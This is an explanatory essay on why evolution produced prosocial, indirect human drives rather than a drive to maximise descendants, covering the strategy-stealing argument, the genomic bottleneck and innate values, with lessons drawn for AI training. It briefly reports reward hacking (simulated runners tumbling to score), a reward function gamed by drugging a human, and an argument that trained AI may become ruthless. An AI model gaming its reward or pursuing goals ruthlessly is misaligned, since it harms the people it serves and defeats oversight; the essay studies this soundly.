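# Why evolution gave humans prosocial drives rather than a drive to maximise descendants, and what follows for AI training

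## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which an inherited trait spreads through a population because individuals with the trait leave more surviving offspring than others. Humans are a product of this process, yet few of them organise their lives around having as many descendants as they can. They fall in love, use contraception, adopt other people's children, stay loyal to friends and send money to strangers. Evolutionary biologists, psychologists and economists study why people have wants like these rather than one overriding wish for descendants. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also study this question, because they shape behaviour by strengthening whatever scores well, much as selection favours traits that leave more offspring.

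The online essay *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* describes both sides of the puzzle. Most people want children, and some go through fertility treatment to have them, although contraception would let them have sex without having children. In this respect, people do roughly what selection would favour. But they also adopt, work for wildlife conservation and pay for malaria nets on other continents. A commenter under the essay added a starker example, estimating that a man could father hundreds of children through a British sperm clinic at little cost beyond travel, yet almost no man tries. The commenter gives no sources for the numbers, but rough ones are enough because the gap between how many children men could father this way and how many they do is so wide.

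### What selection favours

An organism can spread its genes by helping relatives reproduce as well as by having offspring, because relatives carry many of the same genes. A gene that disposes a woman to help raise her sister's children may become more common even if she has fewer children herself, because her nieces and nephews have a better than average chance of carrying it. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton formalised this idea and stated the condition under which such help spreads, known as Hamilton's rule. Inclusive fitness, his measure of an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, adds its effect on its own number of offspring to its effects on relatives' numbers of offspring, with each effect on a relative weighted by relatedness.

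The weights in inclusive fitness are degrees of relatedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* defines relatedness as the probability that two individuals share a given gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for full cousins. If a woman enables her full sister to raise two extra children, each weighted by 1/2, she adds as much to her inclusive fitness as by raising one extra child of her own. Adoption remains an anomaly even when relatives' children are counted, because adoptive parents usually have no blood tie to the child and can expect little in return.

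Genes and evolution have no aims. Calling genes "selfish", or saying what evolution "wants", is shorthand for some gene variants leaving more copies than others.

### Why a trait evolved and what the creature wants

A father gets up at three in the morning because his baby daughter is crying. His behaviour has two correct explanations. His motive is that he loves her and cannot bear the sound. The function of his behaviour is to help her survive. Over many generations, infants survived more often when their parents responded to crying, so genes disposing parents to respond became common.

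Biologists distinguish between ultimate and proximate causes, a distinction that *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* traces to Ernst Mayr. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, hold that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both kinds of explanation. Their example, which the commentary *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* retells, is a crying baby. The ultimate explanation is that crying signals the baby's needs, but the baby need not know this. The proximate cause is that she is hungry or cold.

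Philosophers use "ultimate" in nearly the opposite way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* defines an ultimate desire as a desire for something for its own sake, and an instrumental desire as one a person has because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. The father's wish that his daughter be well is therefore an ultimate desire in the philosopher's sense and a proximate cause in the biologist's. It is safer to use "function" for what a trait evolved to do and "motive" for what a person wants.

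A person can have a motive without caring about its evolutionary function. The essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* illustrates this with sexual attraction. Heterosexual men are attracted to features that used to correlate with fertility and health, such as unwrinkled skin, and a man who learns that a particular woman is infertile does not find her less attractive. Similarly, adoptive parents can love a child who has inherited none of their genes. Sexual attraction and parental love are both indirect drives, meaning innate drives towards something that used to correlate with reproductive success, rather than towards reproductive success itself.

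In a stable environment, an indirect drive and a direct one may lead to much the same behaviour. The behaviour differs when the environment changes faster than a species can adapt, which *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology* calls adaptive lag. Reliable contraception is one such change, because people still desire sex but have far fewer children as a result of it. Even the wish for children is arguably an indirect drive. One commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* observed that people who want children often devote themselves to one or two, when having fifteen, of whom eight survive, would spread more genes. Another doubted that it would, since eight half-starved children might never find mates.

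An innate drive is a motive whose source is built by genes, such as hunger, parental love or the wish for approval. A learned strategy is something a person picks up during life because it serves a motive they already have. The father, for example, had to learn that walking up and down the hallway settles this particular baby. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposes that innate drives and learned strategies depend on different parts of the brain. On his account, the cortex and striatum contain learning algorithms that start out random, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain circuitry that genes specify, including the drives behind compassion, friendship, spite and norm-following. This is a hypothesis, and Byrnes subtitles it "a sketch".

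Some motives fall between an innate drive and a learned strategy. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* discusses work by the philosophers Piccinini and Schulz, who point out that reward can teach a creature new desires as well as new behaviours. A child whom adults praise for kindness may grow up wanting other people to do well as an end in itself. Her concern is then learned, but it is no longer a means of getting praise.

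### Kind behaviour, kind motives and ruthless agents

Prosocial behaviour benefits others or upholds a shared norm, whatever the motive. A mother bear who risks her life for her cubs behaves prosocially, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on altruism uses her as an example of helping that implies nothing about motive. A prosocial motive aims at the good of others, or at keeping shared norms, for its own sake. The father has one if he wants his daughter to be well and would still want it if nobody ever found out.

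A ruthless agent lacks any such motive. It cares about other people and norms only so far as they affect its own goal. It could still be a generous neighbour for forty years if generosity served that goal. A ruthless reproducer is a hypothetical human whose only basic goal is to have as many descendants as possible. He too would get up at three in the morning for his daughter, because she could give him no grandchildren if she died. An observer would have trouble telling him from the loving father. According to the strategy-stealing argument, which starts from this likeness, he could copy any useful thing a loving parent does and so leave at least as many descendants.

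Cruelty is different from ruthlessness. In a comment on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 essay about future "artificial superintelligence", a reader objected that human history is full of people doing terrible things, and named Caesar in Gaul, the Belgian Congo and factory farming. The essayist replied that a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath in the ordinary sense, but agreed that people who are not ruthless can still be callous. A soldier who burns a village and longs for his children is dangerous, but he cares about his children for their own sake. Psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, comes closer to ruthlessness.

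The same exchange included a thought experiment meant to isolate motive. Alice, a retired hospice nurse, is alone with her dying daughter Beth in a house cut off by a blizzard. Nobody will learn what she does. She can torment Beth out of curiosity, wash the dishes, or make Beth's last hours as comfortable and loving as she can. The essayist predicted that more than nine in ten Alices would comfort Beth, and took this to show that people care about others without an incentive. The reader accepted the prediction but doubted that it applies widely, because parents love their children but many people leave their own parents uncared for. Nobody has run the experiment, so both remarks rest on common sense.

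The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a study in which Daniel Batson and his associates gave students notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student, and then an unexpected chance to spend time with her. Some students believed that nobody would know if they declined, while others believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know. The researchers also asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read her notes with detachment. Those who imagined her feelings offered more of their time whether or not anyone would know, which counts against the idea that sympathetic people help only because they fear looking bad.

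In another of Batson's experiments, students watched "Elaine", an actress on a recording, receive what looked like electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Students who had reason to think Elaine was similar to them tended to volunteer even when they were free to leave. But in a later version, the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, and even sympathetic students were less willing to help if they could leave.

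The matter is not settled, according to the encyclopedia. Even when no other person is watching, a student may believe that God is, and may fear punishment if she refuses to help. She may also want to comply with a norm of helping people in trouble. The doubt about norms does not matter for the question of why people are not ruthless, because wanting to keep a shared norm for its own sake is already a prosocial motive. The doubt about divine punishment is more serious, because a believer with no concern for Janet could help her out of fear.

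Studies of young children give modest support to the view that the motive to help is innate. Felix Warneken and his collaborators found that toddlers of about eighteen months will cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even if they have to stop playing with a new toy to do it. Children seem to start managing their reputations in a sophisticated way only later, so calculation is unlikely to explain this behaviour. The support is only modest because the toddlers may have learned to help from earlier rewards.

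### Reward, planning and imitation

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* gives the example of Bob, a mathematician who tries a proof strategy on a certain type of problem and fails. He is then less likely to try that strategy on similar problems, and countless such adjustments help make him good at mathematics. The father learns about the hallway in the same way. In a machine, a program scores the system's attempts and adjusts its internal settings to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent.

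The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. For a game-playing program, it can be as simple as one point for each win. The brain's counterpart is the set of innate drives, so the end of the crying, or a smile, can reward the father as a point rewards the program. A reward function may fail to capture what its designers intended. As the essay on ruthless AI points out, a machine that scores highly whenever "the human is happy" can get a high score by forcibly drugging the human.

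Planning means using a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choosing the action with the best predicted result. A father who plans can pack a spare bottle for a train journey without first sitting through one with a hungry baby. Reinforcement learning can shape which outcomes look good to an agent, and planning can then find a way to reach them. Planning also makes calculated kindness possible over long periods, because an agent that foresees the benefits of a good reputation can be kind today to gain a favour years later.

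Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. During this stage, the model learns to predict mostly human-written text, one small piece at a time. To make the model write, a program adds the predicted piece to the text and repeats the process, so a model trained to predict text can imitate it with almost no extra work. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that people cannot learn this way, because predicting what someone else will say concerns sounds, while speaking requires commands to the larynx, and no simple mechanical step turns one into the other. The essay also argues that a model that imitates people is not ruthless by default, because the people it imitates are not. Developers then train the model further, partly by RL, and researchers disagree about how much of its abilities comes from that later stage.

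### How the question came to concern AI

Selection depends only on the spread of genes, yet it produced fathers who love their daughters. Training that depends only on scores might likewise produce machines with sincere concern for people. One commenter on the essay about ruthless AI expects roughly this outcome. In the commenter's view, pressure on early humans to seem like good allies made many of them good allies in fact, and similar pressure on AI systems will probably have the same effect. The essay argues instead that RL and planning yield ruthless agents unless designers find a way to prevent it, and that nobody yet knows how.

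Others draw their lesson from the gap between function and motive. People who use contraception feel no duty to evolution for giving them their desires, and *humans aren't fitness maximizers* warns that an AI may be just as indifferent to its makers' intentions. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* was more hopeful, arguing that human brains fairly reliably grow up kind, whatever the evolutionary reason, and that engineers could study how this happens, much as the Wright brothers learned from birds without having to re-evolve them. Another commenter replied that people are kind mostly to one another and much less so to weaker creatures, and that humans would be the weaker creatures beside a sufficiently powerful machine.

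## The argument that a ruthless reproducer should leave more descendants

In the comments on his essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Steven Byrnes imagined a clever human who plans ahead and has a ruthless drive to have lots of grandchildren. He argued that this person would have more grandchildren than someone with the usual drives, such as the desire to fall in love. If something the ordinary person does is a good way to get grandchildren, the ruthless one can notice this and do the same. Byrnes called this reasoning strategy-stealing.

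Byrnes also raised the obvious objection that humans evolved love and curiosity, which looks like evidence against the argument. He answered that natural selection has no way to build a ruthless drive for grandchildren into a brain, and that humans plan too poorly to make good use of one anyway. He therefore accepts the argument's logic but denies that early humans met its conditions.

### Where the argument comes from

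The name comes from the mathematics of board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. The game cannot end in a draw. John Nash, who rediscovered Hex as a student at Princeton in 1948, proved that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if he were the second player. If the strategy required a stone in the cell he had already filled, he could place one somewhere else. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy, and since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

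*Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) explains that the proof works only because an extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex. The same reasoning fails in chess, where a player sometimes has to make a move that weakens a good position.

Nash's proof also doesn't show what the winning first move is. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved that finding such a move is "PSPACE-hard" in general for two classes of games that allow strategy-stealing proofs, one of which includes Hex. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for solving one. Particular games in these classes can be much easier, but in general a strategy-stealing proof that a good plan exists may not help anyone find it.

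Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* extended the idea of copying to many players who divide a fixed total among themselves under rules that treat everyone alike. Suppose that 100 players form two alliances, one of 25 and one of 75. The larger alliance can split into three groups of 25, each of which copies the smaller alliance's strategy. Each of the four groups then expects a quarter of the total, so the larger alliance expects three quarters. Taylor pointed out that the larger alliance must know something about its rival's strategy to copy it. Good actions also depend on circumstances such as location, so an exact copy may not work for a player in a different situation.

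The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew on this result in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He suggested that humans working with AI systems that share their aims could roughly match any strategy rival AI systems might use to gain influence, and so keep their share of influence. He also listed eleven ways this might fail.

Byrnes's argument about grandchildren is simpler than any of these. It compares two people who have the same options but choose differently, so it involves no opponent or fixed prize.

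### The proof and its four conditions

Suppose an ordinary man and a ruthless reproducer are in the same circumstances and have the same set *A* of life plans open to them. Let *G*(*a*) be the average number of grandchildren that a plan *a* would produce. The ordinary man follows some plan *p* because he loves his family, likes his friends and gets hungry. The ruthless reproducer follows the plan *r* with the highest *G* in *A*. Since *p* is also in *A*, *G*(*r*) ≥ *G*(*p*). The ruthless reproducer therefore has at least as many grandchildren on average as the ordinary man, and more if *p* was not already one of the best plans.

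This proof needs four conditions:

- The goal can be installed. Genes must be able to build a brain whose basic goal is to have descendants, or there will be no ruthless reproducer to choose *r*.
- The agent knows what serves the goal. He can only choose the plan that looks best to him, so his estimates of *G* have to be accurate.
- Calculation is free. Comparing plans must not use up time, food or opportunities that would themselves have led to grandchildren.
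- Motives stay hidden. A plan must have the same results whatever the reason for following it, which is false if other people can tell what he wants and treat him accordingly.

An example with invented numbers shows how each condition matters. Suppose a man in a farming village can stay near his ageing parents and take good care of his children, which would give him 8 grandchildren. He can abandon his parents for better land and care for his children there, which would give him 10. Or he can father children with many women and help none of them, but many of the children would die, leaving him 5 grandchildren. The ordinary man loves his parents and his children, so he stays and has 8. The ruthless reproducer leaves and has 10. He is as attentive a father as the ordinary man, because he would have fewer grandchildren if he neglected his children.

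| Plan | Actual grandchildren | A poorly informed man's estimate | After the cost of calculating | If others can read his motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near parents and care for children | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Leave parents and care for children | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Father many children and help none | 5 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

If genes cannot produce a desire for descendants, the closest they can come might be an overpowering desire for sex. A man with that desire follows the third plan and has 5 grandchildren. A true ruthless reproducer who is poorly informed may choose the same plan, because he counts the births but does not foresee the deaths. He expects 12 grandchildren but also ends up with 5.

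If calculation takes time, the ruthless reproducer may identify the best plan and still have fewer grandchildren than the ordinary man. In the table, the time he spends calculating leaves him with 7 grandchildren, three fewer than he would otherwise have. The ordinary man loses no time this way, because he looks after his children without working out whether that will bring him more descendants. If motives are visible, neighbours who know that the ruthless reproducer would desert them may refuse to help him, and women may refuse to marry him. Each plan then brings him four fewer grandchildren, and his best plan leaves him with 6.

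The ruthless reproducer starts with an advantage of two grandchildren, so if calculation lost him only one, he would still have more than the ordinary man. His advantage comes only from cases where love leads the ordinary man to a worse plan. The more closely ordinary drives track reproductive success, the smaller this advantage is, and the smaller the loss needed to cancel it.

Even when all four conditions hold, the proof establishes only that the ruthless reproducer leaves more descendants. Natural selection favours inclusive fitness, which is slightly different because it also gives weight to the relatives he helps. Suppose that he could save four of his sister's children but uses the food to raise one more child of his own. He gains one descendant, but each of his sister's children counts half as much as his own child towards inclusive fitness, so he gives up the equivalent of two children.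 The goal that would serve his genes best is maximising inclusive fitness, which is more abstract than maximising descendants.

### Whether people already have such a drive

The argument is a puzzle only if people lack a drive to spread their genes. Biologists have often modelled animals as if they maximised fitness when they look for food or choose mates, and these models have been useful. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992) rejected this as a description of how organisms make decisions, writing in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. An organism executes an adaptation when it acts on that trait, whether or not the trait still helps it reproduce.

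For example, the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals would start to enjoy lettuce and dislike cheeseburgers, which does not happen. An essay on the website Read the Sequences describes human taste buds as adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, without chocolate. People still have the same taste buds now that chocolate is cheap.

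One objection is that Tooby and Cosmides confuse how an organism works with what it achieves. A chess computer only executes instructions, but that is how it finds strong moves, and it makes sense to say that it is trying to win. By the same reasoning, a person who executes adaptations could be maximising fitness. But the two cases differ in unfamiliar situations. A chess computer still looks for winning moves in a position nobody has seen before, whereas people surrounded by cheap chocolate still crave sugar even when eating more of it doesn't help them reproduce.

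The AI researcher Nate Soares applies a similar test to people's wishes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a mechanism that better does what this enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading you to safe places with plenty of food. If the change would put off potential mates, you would also be made more attractive to compensate. A fitness maximiser would accept, but Soares says he would refuse, and he expects his readers to refuse without first estimating how many descendants they would gain. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children exchanged their genes for silicon. These are appeals to intuition with no survey to support them, but I doubt many parents would say yes.

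### What people do about having children

The number of children people actually have is better evidence. World fertility was about five children per woman in the early 1960s. A commenter under the 2023 essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* put the current figure at 2.3, without a source, and compared it with the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. South Korea's rate fell below one in 2018. Fewer children now die young, so parents need fewer births to raise the same number to adulthood, but this explains only part of the fall.

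Surveys in rich countries also usually find that people consider two children, or slightly more, ideal. Many have fewer than they say they want, so cost and circumstance hold some of them back. But someone whose only basic goal was to leave as many descendants as possible would not give two as the ideal.

Another commenter under the same essay observed that the people most able to choose how many children they have choose, on average, to have fewer. One possible explanation is that two children with every advantage leave more descendants in the long run than ten poor ones, and a reader of Soares's essay mentioned Dutch families who have kept their fortunes for four hundred years. Other readers doubted this explanation because nearly all children in a rich country survive without an expensive upbringing. One added that a fitness maximiser would at least feel tempted to have many poor children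 if that produced more descendants, whereas most parents find the idea repellent.

Sperm donation is the most direct test of this argument. The previous section mentioned an estimate that a man could father hundreds of children through a British clinic. But a reader of Soares's essay who had looked into it reported that sperm banks accept between 1% and 10% of applicants, and that customers then pass over many of the men accepted. Donors also have to donate regularly and abstain from sex beforehand, which makes it harder to find a partner. So a typical man who applied would probably have no children this way.

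But even a small chance of dozens of children would strongly appeal to somebody who wanted descendants above all else, and applying to a sperm bank takes little effort. Sperm banks even pay their donors. Yet most men have never looked into donating, and the simplest explanation is that they do not have this goal. Poor planning is a weak explanation, since filling in a form takes hardly any planning. Fear that others will see through a selfish motive is also a weak explanation, since clinics do not require donors to love their future children.

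### Two ways of measuring success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that critics of evolution's results measure success wrongly. He counts copies of human genes, and estimates that by this standard humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. He also argues that if intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, there should be traces of earlier species that developed technology and then died out because they bred too little, such as ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, but there are none.

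Cannell thinks that a mind built only to pursue fitness consciously would probably have been a bad design, and that a mixture of overlapping drives worked better. He does not claim that most people consciously pursue fitness, so he and Soares largely agree about ordinary psychology. Soares asks what individual people want and what they would choose if that conflicted with fitness, while Cannell asks how many copies of their genes there are. Both can be right, because people who want sex, love and healthy children can become very numerous without wanting to spread their genes.

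Several commenters objected to Cannell's measure. Selection within a population favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total population falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that women in a population have 2.0 surviving children each, just enough to replace the population. A new gene gives its carriers 0.1 extra children but makes life harder for everyone, so that each woman loses up to 0.4 children as the gene spreads. When half the women carry it, carriers have 1.9 children and the others have 1.8, so the gene continues to spread. When every woman carries it, they all have 1.7 and the population shrinks. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it would help the whole population.

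Another commenter replied that relative frequency gives absurd results too. A gene that reduced a population from a million to ten, and was then present in all ten, would count as a complete success. Cannell replied that groups and species compete with one another, so genes that damage their own population tend to fail in the end. His critics answered that nearly all selection takes place between members of the same population. This dispute matters for deciding whether humans are an evolutionary success, but neither measure is much evidence about motives. One commenter, who preferred to measure success by total body mass, noted that cattle outweigh humans because people breed them for food, which is no reason to think that cattle want descendants.

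Cannell's other evidence does concern motives. He points to old noble families and their talk of bloodlines, to the biblical instruction to "be fruitful and multiply", and to people who seem to deliberately pursue something like inclusive fitness. A reader of Soares's essay also reported knowing people, mostly women, who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind, though the reader thought they were a small minority.

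Such people exist, but it is less clear what they want. Another reader suggested looking at what they don't do. A woman who wanted to spread her genes by any available means would donate eggs and urge her brothers to donate sperm. The typical woman who wants to raise children well does neither. A nobleman who cared about his bloodline often also cared about his family's name, land and rank, and would have made many of the same decisions if he had cared only about those. This evidence shows that some people strongly want children or a lasting family, but not that they have a basic desire for descendants from which their other desires follow.

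### When the environment changes faster than the drive

The earlier example of adaptive lag was contraception, but the link between sex and children was never perfect. Cannell notes that condom-like contraceptives are at least 5,000 years old and that many early societies knew of herbal methods. Modern methods are far more reliable, so a person who would love a baby if they had one may never have a child.

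Studies of twins and of DNA suggest that genetic differences account for some of the variation in family size, though usually a modest part. If people who want children more also have more of them, and pass on the genes that contribute to this desire, selection should eventually make the desire more common. Some commenters under Cannell's essay expect this, and think that today's low birth rates are temporary.

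The process is slow, however. In a standard model of selection, the average number of children rises each generation by the heritable part of the variance in family size divided by the current average. If the average is 2, the variance is 2 and a tenth of the variance is heritable, the increase is 0.1 × 2 ÷ 2, or 0.1 children per generation. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, two or three generations ago, so selection would have added only 0.2 or 0.3 children per woman since then. Changes in schooling, work, housing and religion can easily have larger effects in that time, and they can change which genes lead to larger families.

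If selection continued in this direction for long enough, it would most likely produce people who want babies more intensely than people do today. That desire would be another indirect drive. A woman who had it might want eight children and still have no interest in donating her eggs, because she would never hold the resulting babies.

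## What genes can and cannot build into a brain

Byrnes denies the first condition of the strategy-stealing argument, that genes can install the goal of having descendants. One reason is that every child has to learn what a descendant is, and no gene can fix in advance which of the child's neurons will represent the idea. A less important reason is that a genome holds far too little information to describe a brain in detail.

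### How much a genome holds

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, compared the human genome with the brain's wiring. The genome is a string of about 3 × 10⁹ chemical letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries at most 2 bits of information, and the whole string carries at most

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

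or about 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte, roughly an hour of streaming video.

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. Each has at least 10³ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, which makes about 10¹⁴ synapses in all. A complete wiring list would have to name the target of every synapse. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so the list would need

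10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A list of which neurons connect to which in a human brain would contain about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, even if the whole genome described the brain. The list would also leave out how strong each connection is.

A very small animal's genome has enough room to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection has 302 × 302 entries, or about 9 × 10⁴ bits. Its genome can carry about 2 × 10⁸ bits, enough for about two thousand copies of the table. The worm's wiring is much the same from one individual to the next.

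Human genes can't specify a brain connection by connection, so they specify rules that growing neurons follow. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size, though it would not produce a complex brain. Zador calls this compression of innate structure into a small genome the "genomic bottleneck". *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), a later paper from his laboratory, likewise describes brain development as following orderly rules rather than a look-up table.

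One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, but even a human genome 40 times larger would be about 15,000 times too small for the full list. Counting letters also makes DNA look more like a computer file than it is. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) describes the genome as neither a blueprint nor an algorithm. The 750 megabytes are best read as an upper limit on the information the genome can carry, not as a measure of how much "code" it contains.

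### Squeezing a network through a small code

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues later tested how much ability can pass through a bottleneck. They used artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weight. They trained a large network on a task and used a much smaller network as its "genome". Given the labels of any two units in the large network, the small one outputs the weight of the connection between them.

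The researchers trained the large network for a while, adjusted the small one to reproduce its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the rebuilt network before giving it any further training, much as one might test a newborn animal. On two image-recognition tasks, where guessing scores 10%, they got these results:

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score after ordinary training |
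|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the researchers shuffled the digit network's weights, keeping the same values but moving them to different connections, its score fell to chance. The small code had therefore carried the pattern of connections, not just a good range of weights. In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million weights still played very well from the start after roughly 3,500-fold compression.

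Compression sometimes improved a network's behaviour. In a task called HalfCheetah, a simulated animal is rewarded for moving forward quickly. Networks that started with random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide along on their backs, which the researchers describe as reward hacking. Networks that had passed through a 4.9-fold bottleneck ran normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers raised the simulated gravity by half. A small code may be unable to hold odd tricks that work in only one setting. But networks built to recognise digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks that started from scratch.

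Even the strongest of these compressions falls far short of the 600,000-fold gap in humans. The method also put each generation's learned weights back into the "genome", an advantage that animals lack. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic, though they expect natural selection to have a similar overall effect. The experiments show that a short code can hold a skill, but not how easily random mutation and selection would find that code.

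### Why a small genome could still hold a precise drive

If two thousand numbers can encode most of the ability to read digits, a genome is large enough to encode a precise motive. Deer mice provide evidence for this. Zador describes closely related species that dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by a foster mother of another species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

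A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay about genes and motives, guessed that describing people's innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. If the reward circuits took 5,000 lines of 50 characters, at 8 bits a character, the description would be 2 million bits long, or about 0.03% of the genome's capacity.

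"Maximise your descendants" is only three words long, but it is a sufficient description only for a reader who already knows what descendants are. Genes would have to build that concept into the brain or provide a way to locate it there after the child has learned it. So even though a list of ordinary human drives would fill pages, the difference in length doesn't show that a ruthless reproducer would be easier to specify than a normal person.

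This difficulty did not arise in the compression experiments, because each pixel always entered the network at the same unit and each output always stood for the same digit. The small code did not have to locate a concept that the large network had learned and stored in an unpredictable place.

### Pointing at a concept that each brain learns for itself

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner thinks this difficulty rules out most innate values as people usually imagine them. He starts with the example of engineers who want an AI system to value trees. The system will learn what a tree is, but the engineers can't know before training which of its internal parts will represent trees, so they can't attach a reward to those parts in advance.

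Turner argues that genes are in the same position. To give people an innate fear of death itself, genes would need to build a circuit that activates when a person thinks about death. But the idea of death forms during childhood, in neurons whose location genes do not determine. The same goes for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or another person's higher status. Sensory signals are different because they arrive at places that genes do determine. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, and that detector could trigger reward.

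It looks very hard for genes to tie a drive to the concept "descendant". A small girl may learn that Granny is her mother's mother, and later that she might have grandchildren herself. Which neurons come to represent this will depend on her language, her family and everything else she has learned. Descendants also have no look, sound or smell in common, and she will never perceive a great-grandson born after her death.

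Turner disputes the idea that brains learn similar things in a similar order and so store the concept of a person in roughly the same place. According to Turner, people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people store "person" would connect to something else in a blind person's brain. If concern for others depended on that circuit, blind people would lack it, but they do care about others.

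This is a good argument against a circuit that checks a fixed location, but other designs are possible. Genes might supply a few crude patterns and attach reward to whichever neurons later respond to them most strongly. Turner allows for such workarounds but considers them unlikely. He first put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher, and then lowered it to 3%.

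Turner made the last change after reading about a 1950s debate over whether chicks peck by instinct. Kuo's research had traced pecking to movements that chicks make inside the egg, and the psychologist Lehrman objected that calling pecking innate explains nothing about how it develops. Lehrman's objection is fair, but it is weak evidence for Turner's conclusion. Chicks make these movements reliably because genes and eggs are reliable, so selection can still shape the pecking that develops from them.

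### How a simple cue can lead to a learned concern

Byrnes agrees that genes do not locate learned concepts directly, but he thinks that innate circuits can still steer learning towards them. In the father's case, roughly, the sound of his daughter crying would reach his brainstem along a fixed route, and a circuit there would respond to the acoustic pattern of a baby's cry by making him uneasy. Meanwhile his cortex would be learning to recognise his daughter, her cot and her habits, and other parts of his brain would be learning which of these predict the unease. In time he would feel uneasy before she made a sound, for example when he noticed that he had left her blanket on the train. He would then care about how his daughter is, although the circuit that started the process responds only to a noise.

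Nobody has traced such circuits for friendship or compassion in humans, and concern for someone who isn't present is one of the harder things for Byrnes's account to explain. The students in Batson's experiment helped "Janet Arnold" after reading notes from her, without seeing her face or hearing her voice. Byrnes's account implies that their brains had learned to react to a written description of loneliness through earlier encounters with sad faces and voices. That is plausible, but the experiment does not test it.

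Turner's assumption that the cortex starts out random can also be disputed. Zador points out that babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. He suggests that we learn particular faces using innate scaffolding. More scaffolding would give genes more fixed places to attach a reward. Turner's argument could still hold, because he considers a random cortex sufficient but not necessary for his conclusion. An innate region for faces, for example, would still not contain a representation of great-grandchildren.

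Another objection, from a commenter on Turner's essay, is that the senses are not the only fixed source of information. Long before animals had complex brains, their bodies regulated food, growth and reproduction, and the brains that evolved later could read the state of those systems. So genes could make hunger unpleasant without building a detector for the look of food. Someone replied, accepting much of this but doubting that it helps explain love for one's family. A woman's brain may be able to detect from the state of her body that she is hungry or pregnant, but not how many grandchildren she has.

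### A chick and its mother

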